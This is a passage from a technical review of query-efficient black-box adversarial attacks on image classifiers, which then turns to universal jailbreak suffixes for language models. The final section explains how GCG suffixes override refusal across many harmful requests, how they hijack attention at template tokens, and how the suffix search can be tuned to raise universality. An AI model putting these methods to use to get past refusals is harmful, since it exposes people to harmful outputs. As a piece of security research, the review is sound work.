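Only the first and last steps use experience with the target. The generator replaces only the starting point, so it can be combined with almost any score-based attack. Step 1 also needs the target's scores for the new picture, which takes one query before the attack begins. The published query counts apparently leave this query out, since many of the reported medians are exactly one.

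### How many queries the generator saves

On CIFAR-10, the generator reduced the number of queries Square Attack needed. Against a ResNet-110, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and no particular target class, the mean fell from 227.3 queries to 39.7 and the median from 144.5 to 1, so the first perturbation worked on at least half the images. Five other attacks also reached a median of 1 on this network, though their means stayed between 83 and 205 queries. When the attack had a target class, Square Attack's mean fell from 504.7 to 92.3 queries and its median from 369 to 20.

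How much the generator helped depended on how closely the target resembled the surrogate. The table shows untargeted results for Square Attack:

| Target | Mean queries, alone | Mean queries, with generator | Reduction | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 227.3 | 39.7 | 83% | 144.5 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 342.0 | 57.9 | 83% | 175.5 → 1 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 82.6 | 24.8 | 70% | 28 → 1 |
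| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 210.8 | 123.8 | 41% | 64 → 24 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (surrogate trained on CIFAR-10) | 103.8 | 47.9 | 54% | 17 → 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 (surrogate trained on five other classes) | 288.1 | 220.1 | 24% | 196 → 119 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarial training ("Free") | 871.3 | 724.9 | 17% | 170 → 123.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarial training ("Fast") | 940.5 | 864.9 | 8% | 182 → 137 |

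The ImageNet surrogate was a ResNet-50, like the networks in the last two rows. Yet the generator saved far more queries against a VGG-16, which has a different architecture but ordinary training, than against these adversarially trained networks. What the generator had learned evidently depended more on training than on architecture. In a few cases, it made attacks slightly worse. For example, with the generator, SignHunter needed 1,058 queries instead of 931 on the "Free" network, and its success rate fell by nearly two percentage points.

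Defences that do not change the model's training gave much less protection. One such defence compresses each picture as a JPEG before classifying it. NES alone succeeded against it on only 13.2% of pictures, but with the generator it succeeded on 98.9%. The compression apparently made it hard for NES to estimate a gradient, which an attacker who already has a good perturbation does not need to do.

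#### A commercial service

Yin and colleagues also attacked Imagga, a commercial service that tags pictures with labels and confidence scores. Its model was trained to recognize more than 3,000 types of everyday object, on data unknown to the attackers. They attacked 100 ImageNet pictures with at most 500 queries each, and counted an attack as successful when none of the picture's original top three labels remained in the top three.

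| Attack | Success alone | Success with generator | Mean queries alone | Mean queries with generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 49% | 69% | 50.8 | 13.7 |
| SignHunter | 51% | 82% | 45.3 | 19.5 |
| NES | 44% | 67% | 35.3 | 8.8 |
| Meta Attack | 16% | 61% | 230.1 | 101.4 |

The means cover only successful attacks. With the generator, the median was 1 query for every attack, so Square Attack's first query succeeded on at least 35 of the 100 pictures. The researchers don't report how often random noise of the same size would have removed the three labels, so we can't tell how many of these pictures were easy to attack. They describe tuning the generator on the ready-made surrogate for this test, but don't mention tuning the surrogate on Imagga's answers. The gains may therefore not depend on earlier attacks on the service at all.

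#### Mostly a better first query

The generator saves queries mainly by succeeding on the first query, rather than by shortening the searches that follow. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, the first query succeeded on 60.1% of pictures and the mean over all pictures was 31.7 queries, so the remaining pictures must have averaged about 78. Square Attack alone averaged 72.8 over all the pictures. The generator may still have helped with the remaining pictures, since they are probably harder than average.

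First-query success was 71.3% on VGG-16, 51.3% on a 50-layer wide ResNet, and 30.0% on Inception v3. These rates are for a perturbation budget of 0.05, or 12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed a smaller budget for their universal perturbations, some of which fooled other networks on more than half of all pictures. Yin and colleagues do not compare their generator with a single universal perturbation computed on the same surrogate, so it is unclear how much an attacker gains from adapting the perturbation to each picture.

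### Where the saving comes from

The generator combines practice on the surrogate with experience of the target, and an ablation, in which the researchers remove one part of the method at a time, separates the two. All the versions below start Square Attack on ImageNet pictures:

| Starting point | ResNet-18: first-query success | ResNet-18: mean queries | VGG-16: first-query success | VGG-16: mean queries |
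|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack's own stripes | not reported | 72.8 | not reported | 82.6 |
| Generator that has only learned to imitate PGD | 35.2% | 48.6 | 46.1% | 39.1 |
| Generator with meta-learning, tuned on a fixed surrogate | 57.9% | 35.3 | 70.4% | 30.0 |
| The same, with the surrogate tuned on the target's answers | 60.1% | 31.7 | 71.3% | 24.8 |

Using the target's past answers raised first-query success by only 2.2 percentage points on ResNet-18 and 0.9 on VGG-16, and reduced the mean number of queries by 3.6 and 5.2. On both networks, the attacker achieved about 91% of the total saving over plain Square Attack before using any of those answers. The "experienced" attacker that Yin and colleagues describe therefore gained nearly all of this experience on a different model.

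Another of their experiments shows that practice on many pictures was valuable even though it took place on the surrogate. They compared the generator with the obvious alternative, which is to attack the surrogate separately on each picture and send the result to the target. None of these methods used any answers from the target:

| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the surrogate, separately for each picture | 35.5% | 29.6% | 15.7% |
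| Generator, with no tuning for the new picture | 56.8% | 70.0% | 26.4% |
| Generator, tuned for the new picture on the surrogate | 57.9% | 70.4% | 26.4% |

When the target was the surrogate itself, the order reversed, with PGD succeeding on every picture and the generator on 74%. PGD exploits whatever works on one picture and one set of weights, including weaknesses that other models lack. A rule that has to work on many pictures can rely less on such peculiarities, so more of it carries over to a new model. Transfer across inputs can therefore improve transfer across models. The generator's advantage was smaller over white-box attacks designed to transfer well. When the target was the wide ResNet, one of these attacks did better than a generator trained on its perturbations, by 62.3% to 58.3%.

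Tuning the generator for the new picture added at most about one percentage point, so nearly all the useful information was in the weights φ shared across pictures.

Using the surrogate better also helped more than the target's answers did. Yin and colleagues gave more weight to the connections that skip layers when computing the surrogate's gradients. This raised first-query success from 60.1% to 67.9% on ResNet-18 and from 30.0% to 43.9% on Inception v3, with no additional queries. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) accordingly groups related attacks by their use of priors from outside the target, which the attacks then refine with queries.

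The ablation does not prove that past answers from a target are little help in general. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the ten classes in the test contain 500 pictures, and a gain of 2.2 percentage points is at most 11 pictures, which could partly be chance. The gain also reflects both the target's scores for the new picture and its answers about earlier ones, because the surrogate learns from both.

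There was also little to learn from the two networks in the ablation, because both had trained on the same pictures as the surrogate and the generator was already succeeding on most first queries. The target's answers could matter more where the surrogate predicts the target poorly, as it did for the adversarially trained networks, but Yin and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on those.

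## Does experience with the target itself make later attacks cheaper?

Experience with a target can reduce the queries needed for later attacks on it, but the savings so far have been modest. In the published experiments, reusing the target's earlier responses cut queries by up to about a third, and in one case increased them by two-thirds. In Yin and colleagues' ablation, only about a tenth of the generator's saving came from such responses, because the generator had already learned most of what was useful on a surrogate.

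To test reuse directly, a researcher can attack the same target on many inputs and check whether answers from the early attacks reduce the cost of the later ones. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They started from three hypotheses:

- An adversarial example made on a surrogate is a better starting point for a query attack than the original picture.
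- The labels that the target returns during an attack can be used to tune the surrogates, so that later examples transfer more often.
- The surrogates' gradients can help to estimate the target's gradient.

Only the hypothesis about tuning involves reuse from one input to the next. The researchers found no support for the hypothesis about gradients, because the surrogates' gradients were almost perpendicular to the target's.

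### The hybrid attack

The attack combines surrogates with queries:

1. Choose a picture.
2. Use PGD on several surrogates at once to find a perturbation that fools them.
3. Send the result to the target. If it works, the picture has taken one query.
4. If it fails, start an ordinary query attack from it, staying within the budget around the original picture.
5. Add the altered pictures from that attack, with the labels the target gave them, to the surrogates' training data. Retrain the surrogates from time to time.

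Suya and colleagues tested two query attacks, NES and AutoZoom, on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. Attacks on ordinary models had to produce the least likely label, while any wrong label counted as a success against adversarially trained models, which are much harder to fool. They divided the total number of queries, including those from failed attacks, by the number of successes.

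Better starting points alone cut AutoZoom's queries per success from 1,610 to 282 on MNIST and from 1,203 to 276 on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, more than 60% of the surrogates' examples worked on the first query. On the CIFAR-10 images where the surrogates' example failed, starting from it still reduced the number of queries from 2,143 to 781. On ImageNet, only 3.4% of the examples transferred, yet queries per success fell from 44,354 to 30,089.

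At this stage, however, the attacker had learned nothing from one picture that helped with the next. The savings came from transfer across models.

### Tuning the surrogates on the target's answers

To test reuse, Suya and colleagues retrained the surrogates after every 50 images on MNIST and every 100 on CIFAR-10. They did not try this on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computing. They measured transfer on 1,000 images that the attack had not used.

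The surrogates were first tuned on the target model's outputs for queries made by attacks that started from the original images. On MNIST, this tuning raised the transfer rate from 60.6% to 77.9% with NES queries and to 64.4% with AutoZoom queries. On CIFAR-10, it cut the transfer rate from 65.6% to 33.4% with NES and to 8.6% with AutoZoom.

The full hybrid attack gave a similar split:

| Target | Query attack | Transfer rate, fixed → tuned surrogates | Queries per success, fixed → tuned surrogates |
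|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | AutoZoom | 60.6% → 74.7% | 282 → 194 |
| MNIST, ordinary | NES | 60.6% → 76.9% | 1,000 → 671 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | AutoZoom | 3.4% → 5.1% | 49,776 → 42,755 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | NES | 3.4% → 4.8% | 69,275 → 51,429 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | AutoZoom | 65.6% → 19.7% | 276 → 459 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | NES | 65.6% → 40.7% | 340 → 427 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | AutoZoom | 9.4% → 10.1% | 2,532 → 2,564 |
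| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | NES | 9.4% → 10.7% | 7,317 → 7,303 |

On MNIST, the tuned surrogates saved between 14% and 33% of the queries. The eventual benefit was probably larger, since these averages include the first pictures, which the attacker handled before any tuning. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the AutoZoom attacker used about 170,000 more queries over the 1,000 pictures with tuning than without it.

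#### Why did tuning fail on CIFAR-10?

Suya and colleagues say they don't clearly understand the failure. They suspect that the altered pictures are too similar, because each attack produces many slight variations of one photograph. They also cite Carlini and colleagues, who found that MNIST models learn well from unusual examples, while CIFAR-10 models learn better from typical ones. Possible remedies include mixing in more normal pictures and leaving some of the surrogates untuned, but Suya and colleagues tested neither.

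Tuning also resembles adversarial training, since the surrogates learn from perturbed pictures with labels that are often still correct. In one MNIST experiment, tuning cut the share of pictures on which PGD could fool all the surrogates from 96.6% to 25.2%. This added robustness might explain part of the CIFAR-10 result. When Suya and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates against the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, only 18.4% of the examples transferred, close to the 19.7% they got after tuning with AutoZoom. Robustness can't explain all of it, because on MNIST the tuned surrogates did better against the ordinary target too.

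### Learning which surrogates to use

A few answers from the target may be enough to show which surrogates suit it. On CIFAR-10, surrogates worked much better when their training resembled the target's:

| Target | Surrogates | Transfer rate | Saving with AutoZoom | Saving with NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Three ordinary | 63.6% | 77.1% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary | Two adversarially trained | 18.4% | 35.7% | 31.2% |
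| Adversarially trained | Three ordinary | 10.1% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Adversarially trained | Two adversarially trained | 40.7% | 20.5% | 32.1% |

The savings are relative to the same query attack started from the original picture. Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of the five surrogates and found none that worked well on both targets. Examples made with all five transferred about as often as examples made with only the three ordinary surrogates. The researchers suspect that the attack concentrated on the ordinary surrogates because those were easier to fool.

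They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained could try different surrogates on the first few pictures and keep the best. They did not test this, but a rough estimate suggests it could take few queries. On separate test pictures, the ordinary surrogates' examples fooled the adversarially trained target 9.4% of the time, and the adversarially trained surrogates' examples 37.8%. With 40 examples from each group, or 80 queries in total, the attacker would typically see about 4 successes from the ordinary surrogates and 15 from the adversarially trained ones. Choosing the better group would then reduce the AutoZoom queries needed per success by about 440. The attacker would learn how the target was trained, but would not learn any new weak direction.

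### Attacking the easy inputs first

An attacker who needs only some successes, on any pictures, can save far more by choosing easy ones. Suya and colleagues call this a batch attack and carry it out in two phases:

1. **Try each surrogate example once.** Begin with pictures on which PGD fooled the most surrogates, and among those, the ones that took the fewest steps.
2. **Run query attacks on the remaining pictures.** Begin with those for which the target's scores were already closest to a wrong label.

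Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with ordinary surrogates, this took an average of 20.4 queries to get ten successes from 1,000 pictures. An attacker who chose pictures at random and finished each one before starting the next needed 24,054. Sending each example once in random order took only 100.8 queries, so nearly all of this difference comes from postponing the long searches. The order mattered more in the query phase, where ten further successes took 1,248 queries instead of 26,336.

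On ImageNet, the two-phase attack needed 78,844 queries to succeed on ten of 100 images, compared with 285,855 when the images were attacked in random order. An attacker who knew in advance which images needed the fewest queries would have needed 34,949.

These savings don't depend on a shared weakness, because the attacker ranks each picture using only the surrogates' and the target's responses to that picture. Knowing that other pictures are easier doesn't help an attacker who has to fool the target on a particular one.

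### Tuning a surrogate on changes in the score

In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) had more consistent success tuning the surrogate. Their attack, LeBA, trains it on how the target's scores change from one query to the next, whereas Suya and colleagues trained on labels.

LeBA builds on SimBA, a simple attack that adds a small change to the picture, subtracts it if adding didn't help, and keeps whichever version works. In LeBA, each change is a small blurred spot, placed more often where the surrogate's gradient is large. At regular intervals, LeBA also tries a perturbation made using only the surrogate. The version with a fixed surrogate is called SimBA++.

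After every 24 recorded queries, LeBA adjusts the surrogate so that

g · Δ ≈ γ (log P′ − log P).

Here Δ is the change to the picture, and P and P′ are the target's probabilities for the relevant label before and after the change. The vector g is the gradient of the surrogate's log-probability for that label, and γ allows for a difference in scale between the two models. Suppose γ is 1, and a spot lowers the target's log-probability by 0.02 when the surrogate predicted a drop of 0.01. The adjustment then makes the surrogate more sensitive in that part of the picture. Another, smaller term in the training objective makes the surrogate's probabilities resemble the target's.

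#### A test on new pictures

Yang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures while tuning a ResNet-152 surrogate. They then froze it and used it on 1,000 different pictures. For comparison, they ran the same attack with the original ResNet-152, so the two versions differed only in the surrogate's weights:

| Target | Mean queries, original surrogate | Mean queries, tuned surrogate | Reduction |
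|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 183.0 | 151.3 | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 110.4 | 97.2 | 12% |
| VGG-16 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 2% |
| Inception v4 | 245.1 | 215.9 | 12% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 325.8 | 290.8 | 11% |

This is the clearest evidence that experience with a target can help on new inputs. Because the researchers had stopped the tuning, any advantage must have come from the earlier pictures rather than from learning during the current attack.

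Tuning the surrogate during the attack saved far fewer queries than the untuned surrogate had already saved. On the first set of pictures, SimBA took 874.5 queries on average against Inception v3. The original surrogate reduced this to 295.7, and tuning reduced it further to 243.8, so 92% of the reduction came without reusing any of the target's answers. The corresponding share was 94% for AutoZoom on MNIST in Suya and colleagues' experiment and about 91% in Yin and colleagues' ablation. The three methods are quite different, so this agreement suggests that a good surrogate usually matters far more than past answers from the target.

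Tuning helped about as much against three defended versions of Inception v3, reducing the mean by about 16%. One version compresses the picture, one removes noise from it, and one is adversarially trained. Tuning continued throughout these tests, however, so part of the reduction may come from learning within each picture.

The information in the score changes probably helps explain why LeBA avoided the failure seen on CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues trained the surrogate only to copy the target's probabilities, the mean number of queries against Inception v3 fell from 295.7 to 276.8. Training it only on the score changes lowered the mean to 257.8. The comparison with Suya and colleagues' experiment is indirect, because the two experiments used different datasets, surrogates and query attacks.

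### Agents that practise on the target

*Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to learn an attack by practising on the target itself, without a surrogate. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward.

At each step, the agent receives the current picture, its true label and the target's scores. It changes five of the picture's values by at most 0.05 each, and testing the change takes one query. The reward is how much the change reduces the target's confidence, measured as the gap between the score for the true label and the highest other score. If the gap does not shrink, the attack discards the change. After 1,200 updates, the researchers tested the agent on pictures it had not trained on.

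The table compares it with Square Attack, which starts from scratch on each picture. Both attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Target | Success, agent | Success, Square Attack | Mean queries, agent | Mean queries, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59% | 53% | 315 | 335 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64% | 61% | 259 | 350 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 28% | 31% | 332 | 344 |
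| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45% | 48% | 285 | 263 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60% | 48% | 255 | 273 |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 32% | 29% | 344 | 262 |

The agent succeeded more often and used fewer queries on three of the six targets. Domico and colleagues highlight a larger advantage on the SVHN VGG-16, where a second agent's success rate was 17 percentage points higher with 31% fewer queries. This second agent has no fixed budget and is only rewarded for keeping perturbations small. Its successful perturbations there averaged 0.42 in size, compared with 0.30 for Square Attack, so part of its advantage may come from making larger changes.

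The agents improved with practice. For the agent with a fixed budget, the success rate rose by an average of 9% to 13%, depending on the target's architecture, and the mean number of queries fell by up to 17%. Performance on new pictures was close to that on the practice pictures, so the agent had not simply memorised them. But it may have learned how to attack image classifiers in general rather than the weaknesses of one target. Testing it on a different target would help to show which it learned, but Domico and colleagues leave adapting it to new targets for future work.

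*Deep Q learning for fooling neural networks* (2018) describes an earlier example, in which an agent practised on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and its attacks on 300 others became more successful as training continued.

Many attacks use reinforcement learning without testing whether experience with one picture helps with the next. Krone and colleagues start over with each new picture. *Robustness With Query Efficient Adversarial Attack Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a 100% success rate and fewer queries than other attacks on three ImageNet networks, but a low average query count can come from a better search on each picture as well as from experience with earlier ones. In *RLGPA* (2026), a label-only attack that tries to change few pixels, the illustrated perturbations shrink as the attacker goes from 1,000 to 20,000 queries on the same picture. This improvement within one attack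 doesn't show whether the next picture will need fewer queries.

### When does practice pay for itself?

Practice pays off once the queries it saves exceed the queries it took. If practice takes T queries, and the average cost per input then falls from q₀ to q₁, the break-even point is

T / (q₀ − q₁) inputs.

Yin and colleagues' generator saved Square Attack an average of 187.6 queries per image on one CIFAR-10 network. The generator was trained on a surrogate. If training had instead used 10,000 queries to the target, the total saved would have exceeded that number after 54 images (10,000 / 187.6 ≈ 53.3).

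By the same formula, the queries used for practice can outweigh even a large improvement. Domico and colleagues do not report how many queries their agent's practice took. If each of its 1,200 updates used 2,000 queries, an ordinary setting for this type of training, the total would be 2.4 million. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, the agent used 91 fewer queries per successful attack than Square Attack. Ignoring the small difference in success rates, it would take about 26,000 successes to save as many queries as the practice used. Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread the practice over a long time to avoid detection, or practise on a surrogate instead. Using a surrogate would eliminate most of the practice queries to the target, but the attacker would no longer be learning from the target.

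Whether this experience reduces the total number of queries depends on whether the attacker wanted to fool the earlier pictures anyway. Yang and colleagues used roughly 300,000 queries to attack their first 1,000 pictures on Inception v3, counting each failure as 10,000 queries. An attacker who made those attacks only to tune the surrogate would save about 32 queries on each later picture, and so would need to attack thousands more to make up for the queries already used. If the attacker wanted to fool the first 1,000 pictures anyway, tuning requires no extra queries because it uses answers the attacker already has, and it also reduced the number of queries those first attacks needed.

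The break-even point also depends on the target staying the same. If its owner replaces the model before the attacker reaches that point, some of the practice may be wasted. The extra queries also give a defender who looks for repeated, similar inputs more to detect.

### Separating reuse from other causes

Later attacks can take fewer queries for reasons unrelated to experience. Yang and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on two sets of pictures. Without tuning, the mean fell from 295.7 queries on the first set to 183.0 on the second, a drop of 38%. With tuning, it also fell by 38%, from 243.8 to 151.3. Someone who looked only at the tuned attack could mistake the effect of easier pictures for a lot of learning.

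A convincing test therefore needs several comparisons on the same new inputs:

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| An attacker who practised on the target and then stopped learning, against one who never practised | How much the practice helps on new inputs |
| Practice on this target, against equal practice on another target | How much of the benefit is specific to this target |
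| An attacker who keeps learning, against one who stopped after practice | How much the attacker gains by learning during the test |
| The same attack with the inputs in several random orders | Whether easy inputs happened to come early or late |

Yang and colleagues made the comparison in the first row, and Suya and colleagues made a similar one by measuring transfer on unperturbed pictures. Neither group tested surrogates tuned on a different target. That control would show whether Suya and colleagues' MNIST surrogates had learned something about the target's boundary, or whether training on perturbed pictures improves surrogates for almost any target.

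If practice on a retrained copy of the target helps as much as practice on the target itself, the attacker has learned a weakness that the two models share. If practice on an adversarially trained model also helps as much, the attacker has probably learned something about images or search in general.

Randomizing the order of the pictures evens out their difficulty only on average, so a single order can still be misleading. Comparing attackers on the same pictures is more precise. When measuring a trend over time, researchers should also run an unpractised attacker on the pictures in the same order, so that its query counts show how difficulty changes.

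### Pitfalls in claims of query savings

Researchers often give a new attack more information than the attacks they compare it with, which can distort the results. In a 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues, ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogates, took an average of 1,242 queries, while Square Attack, which uses none, took 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way, trying an adversarial example from the surrogates first and running Square Attack only on the pictures where it failed. This took 117 queries on average and succeeded every time, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF. A study of reuse should likewise give an attacker with no experience of the target the same surrogates and data as an experienced one, and withhold only the target's earlier answers.

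It is easy to overlook the queries an attacker makes only once, in preparation. The survey notes that attackers could copy a model's behaviour once and use the copy in many later attacks. But one efficient method, DisGUIDE, needs at least 4 million queries to do this for CIFAR-10 models. If each input then took 187.6 fewer queries to attack, copying would reduce the total only after more than 21,000 inputs. Queries used to choose an attack's settings count as well. Krone and colleagues optimised their settings against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the same kind of network on which they then measured the attack's efficiency.

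Papers in this field often average query counts over successful attacks only, which can also hide an improvement. When Yang and colleagues used a VGG-16 as the surrogate against Inception v3, the mean was 336.6 queries before tuning and 337.8 after, but the success rate rose from 98.7% to 99.1%. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the mean falls from about 462 to 425.

The survey also warns against testing only in easy settings. When nearly every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, it is hard to tell which method is better, and the ranking may not hold for targeted attacks or adversarially trained models. The results on reuse also vary with the target model. Yang and colleagues' tuning saved 17% on one ordinary network and 2% on another, while Suya and colleagues' tuning had almost no effect on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

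Query counts also leave out the attacker's own computing time. The survey found that running one surrogate attack for longer raised its targeted success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%, with no extra queries to the target during the search. Tuning a surrogate takes time too, which an inexperienced attacker could use to search longer for an example that transfers. If both attackers get the same number of queries but only the experienced one gets this extra computing time, an apparent saving in queries from experience may be one that a longer search would have produced.

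## Do language models have weaknesses shared across prompts?

Language models can also fail in the same way on many inputs. Researchers have found short strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, often get a model to answer it. Some of these strings work on hundreds of requests they were not made for. The share of requests they work on ranges from under 1% for some models to more than half for others.

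### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can only replace one token with another, so they can't take small steps along a gradient as they can when changing an image's pixels.

The attacks in this section also have no norm budget. Most of them leave the request unchanged and add a suffix, and the limit is on the suffix's length. The suffix usually looks like nonsense and a reader would notice it at once, so it is more like a visible patch on an image than a faint perturbation.

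Success also has to be defined differently for chat models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model mislabels the image, but developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so an attack on one succeeds if it gives a harmful answer. Because a model may agree at first and then refuse, or write something useless, researchers usually have another model grade the answers. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found 98.65% agreement between their grader and human judgement.

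Attacks that use one text on many inputs are older than today's chat models. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues described universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that make a language model go wrong on many different texts. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a suffix that overcomes refusal on one request or on many at once. The search uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs the model itself.

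Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, list success rates for both kinds of GCG attack on 159 harmful requests:

| Model | No attack | General attack for all requests | Separate attack for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.0% | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.5% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.0% | 5.5% | 36.0% |
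| Qwen, 7B | 7.0% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen, 14B | 9.5% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

On the Qwen models, the general attack, which is the same for every request, did nearly as well as separate attacks made for each request. On the largest Llama 2 model, separate attacks worked on more than a third of requests, but the general attack worked on only about one in 18. A model can therefore be fairly easy to attack one request at a time and still have few weaknesses shared across requests, at least of the kind this search can find.

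### How many requests does one suffix work on?

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested whether suffixes optimised for one request also work on others in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for a single request, for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They then tested each suffix on 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 combinations. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 1. Scores of at least 0.65 counted as successes, scores of at most 0.35 as failures, and scores in between as borderline.

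A suffix's universality score is the share of all requests on which it succeeds. It corresponds to the fooling rate of a universal perturbation. Most suffixes scored above 2%, or about 15 requests, and the strongest scored between 20% and 60%. Since the search used only one request, nearly all of these successes are transfer across inputs. An attacker who already had one of the strongest suffixes could expect to succeed on the first query for 20% to 60% of similar requests.

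Every suffix was tested on the same 741 requests, so the differences in their scores must come from the suffixes themselves. A few easy requests might explain a score of 2%, but not why another suffix worked on half of the requests.

In a smaller test, the average universality of suffixes each made for a single request varied widely between models, from 2% on Llama 3.1 8B to 11% on Gemma2-2B and 35% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

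Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found an even wider range of success rates. They added 15 suffixes to 29 requests that the suffixes had not been optimised for. The suffixes succeeded 51.3% of the time on Mistral-7B, but only 5.3% on Qwen-1.5-14B and under 1% on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-7B. The researchers conclude that universal suffixes result from insufficient safety training and are not a basic property of transformers, the design behind all these models.

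The topic of the original request made little difference on Mistral. Suffixes made for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests and 79% of requests about other illegal acts. But some of these successes probably come from easy requests, since suffixes from four of the five topics worked every time on requests for misinformation. In a related test, suffixes succeeded 30% of the time after only 10 steps of GCG optimisation and 36% after 500, so Mistral may have been close to answering many of the requests anyway. Random suffixes would be the natural control for this. The 15 suffixes also came from five different models, so the 51.3% figure reflects transfer across models as well as across inputs.

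These are all open models from 2023 and 2024, far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the percentages measured on them don't indicate how often a suffix would work on a current model.

### Tracing the effect to the last tokens before the answer

Ben-Tov and colleagues also looked for the place in the model where a suffix takes effect. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention is the only step that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. A chat system inserts a few template tokens between the user's text and the answer to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. These tokens are the same for every request.

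The first experiment, called attention knockout, blocks one route at a time. In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers prevented a chosen group of later tokens from receiving information directly from the suffix in any layer. Blocking the route from the suffix to the template tokens stopped the attack almost every time, while blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the answer, stopped it only occasionally.

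GCG looks for suffixes that make the model begin its answer by agreeing, but the suffixes evidently do more than that. To test whether the blocked route matters only because it produces those opening words, the researchers supplied an agreeing opening themselves and blocked the route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks that had worked with this opening then failed.

The second experiment, patching, goes in the opposite direction. The researchers formed 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. They reran the failed attack with its text unchanged, but replaced what attention delivered to the template tokens with the values from the successful attack. In most pairs, the model now gave a harmful answer. Also replacing the values at the first few tokens of the answer made harmful answers slightly more common.

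Knockout shows that the attack needs this route, and patching shows that the information reaching the template tokens is usually enough for the attack to work. But patching is less specific than knockout, because it copies everything that attention delivers to those tokens, including what comes from the request itself.

### The dominance score

To measure how much of this information comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues break down the attention output Y at the last template token. In any one layer, Y is a sum of contributions yᵢ, one from each token up to that point. The dominance score of a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, is

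D(T) = (Σ yᵢ over i in T) · Y / ‖Y‖².

The score measures how far the group's contribution points in the same direction as the total, and it is negative if the contribution points against it. The groups' scores add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0.5, −1) and all other tokens (0.5, 0). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75, and the request and the other tokens score 0.125 each.

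Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text, including random characters, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak, on 30 harmful requests. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of the other texts. In one illustrated case, the request's own contribution shrank from about the seventh layer, and the suffix became dominant after the fifteenth. They call this effect hijacking.

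#### Does dominance make a suffix universal?

More universal suffixes tend to have higher dominance. The researchers averaged the dominance score of each of 350 suffixes over a set of harmful requests. They compared these averages with universality using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the suffixes in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was strongest in layers 18 to 21 and reached 0.55 in layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. There was no correlation in the first and last layers. The most universal suffixes all had unusually high dominance.

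Choosing the best of many layers can exaggerate a correlation, but the researchers chose layer 20 using ten requests and found similar correlations on twenty others. The pattern also held among only the attacks that ended in refusal, so high dominance is not just a by-product of a successful attack.

The correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for only about 30% (0.55 squared) of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranks. The knockout experiment shows that an attack fails when the route is closed, but it doesn't establish whether dominance causes universality. A third property, such as what information a suffix sends along the route, might increase both.

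Ben-Tov and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing the search to also favour suffixes that receive more attention from the template tokens. Average universality rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Suppressing the mechanism has the opposite effect. Both results suggest that dominance contributes to universality, though the suffixes found by the changed search may differ in other ways. The evidence comes from one family of attacks, and the detailed analysis mostly from one small model.

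### A shared refusal direction

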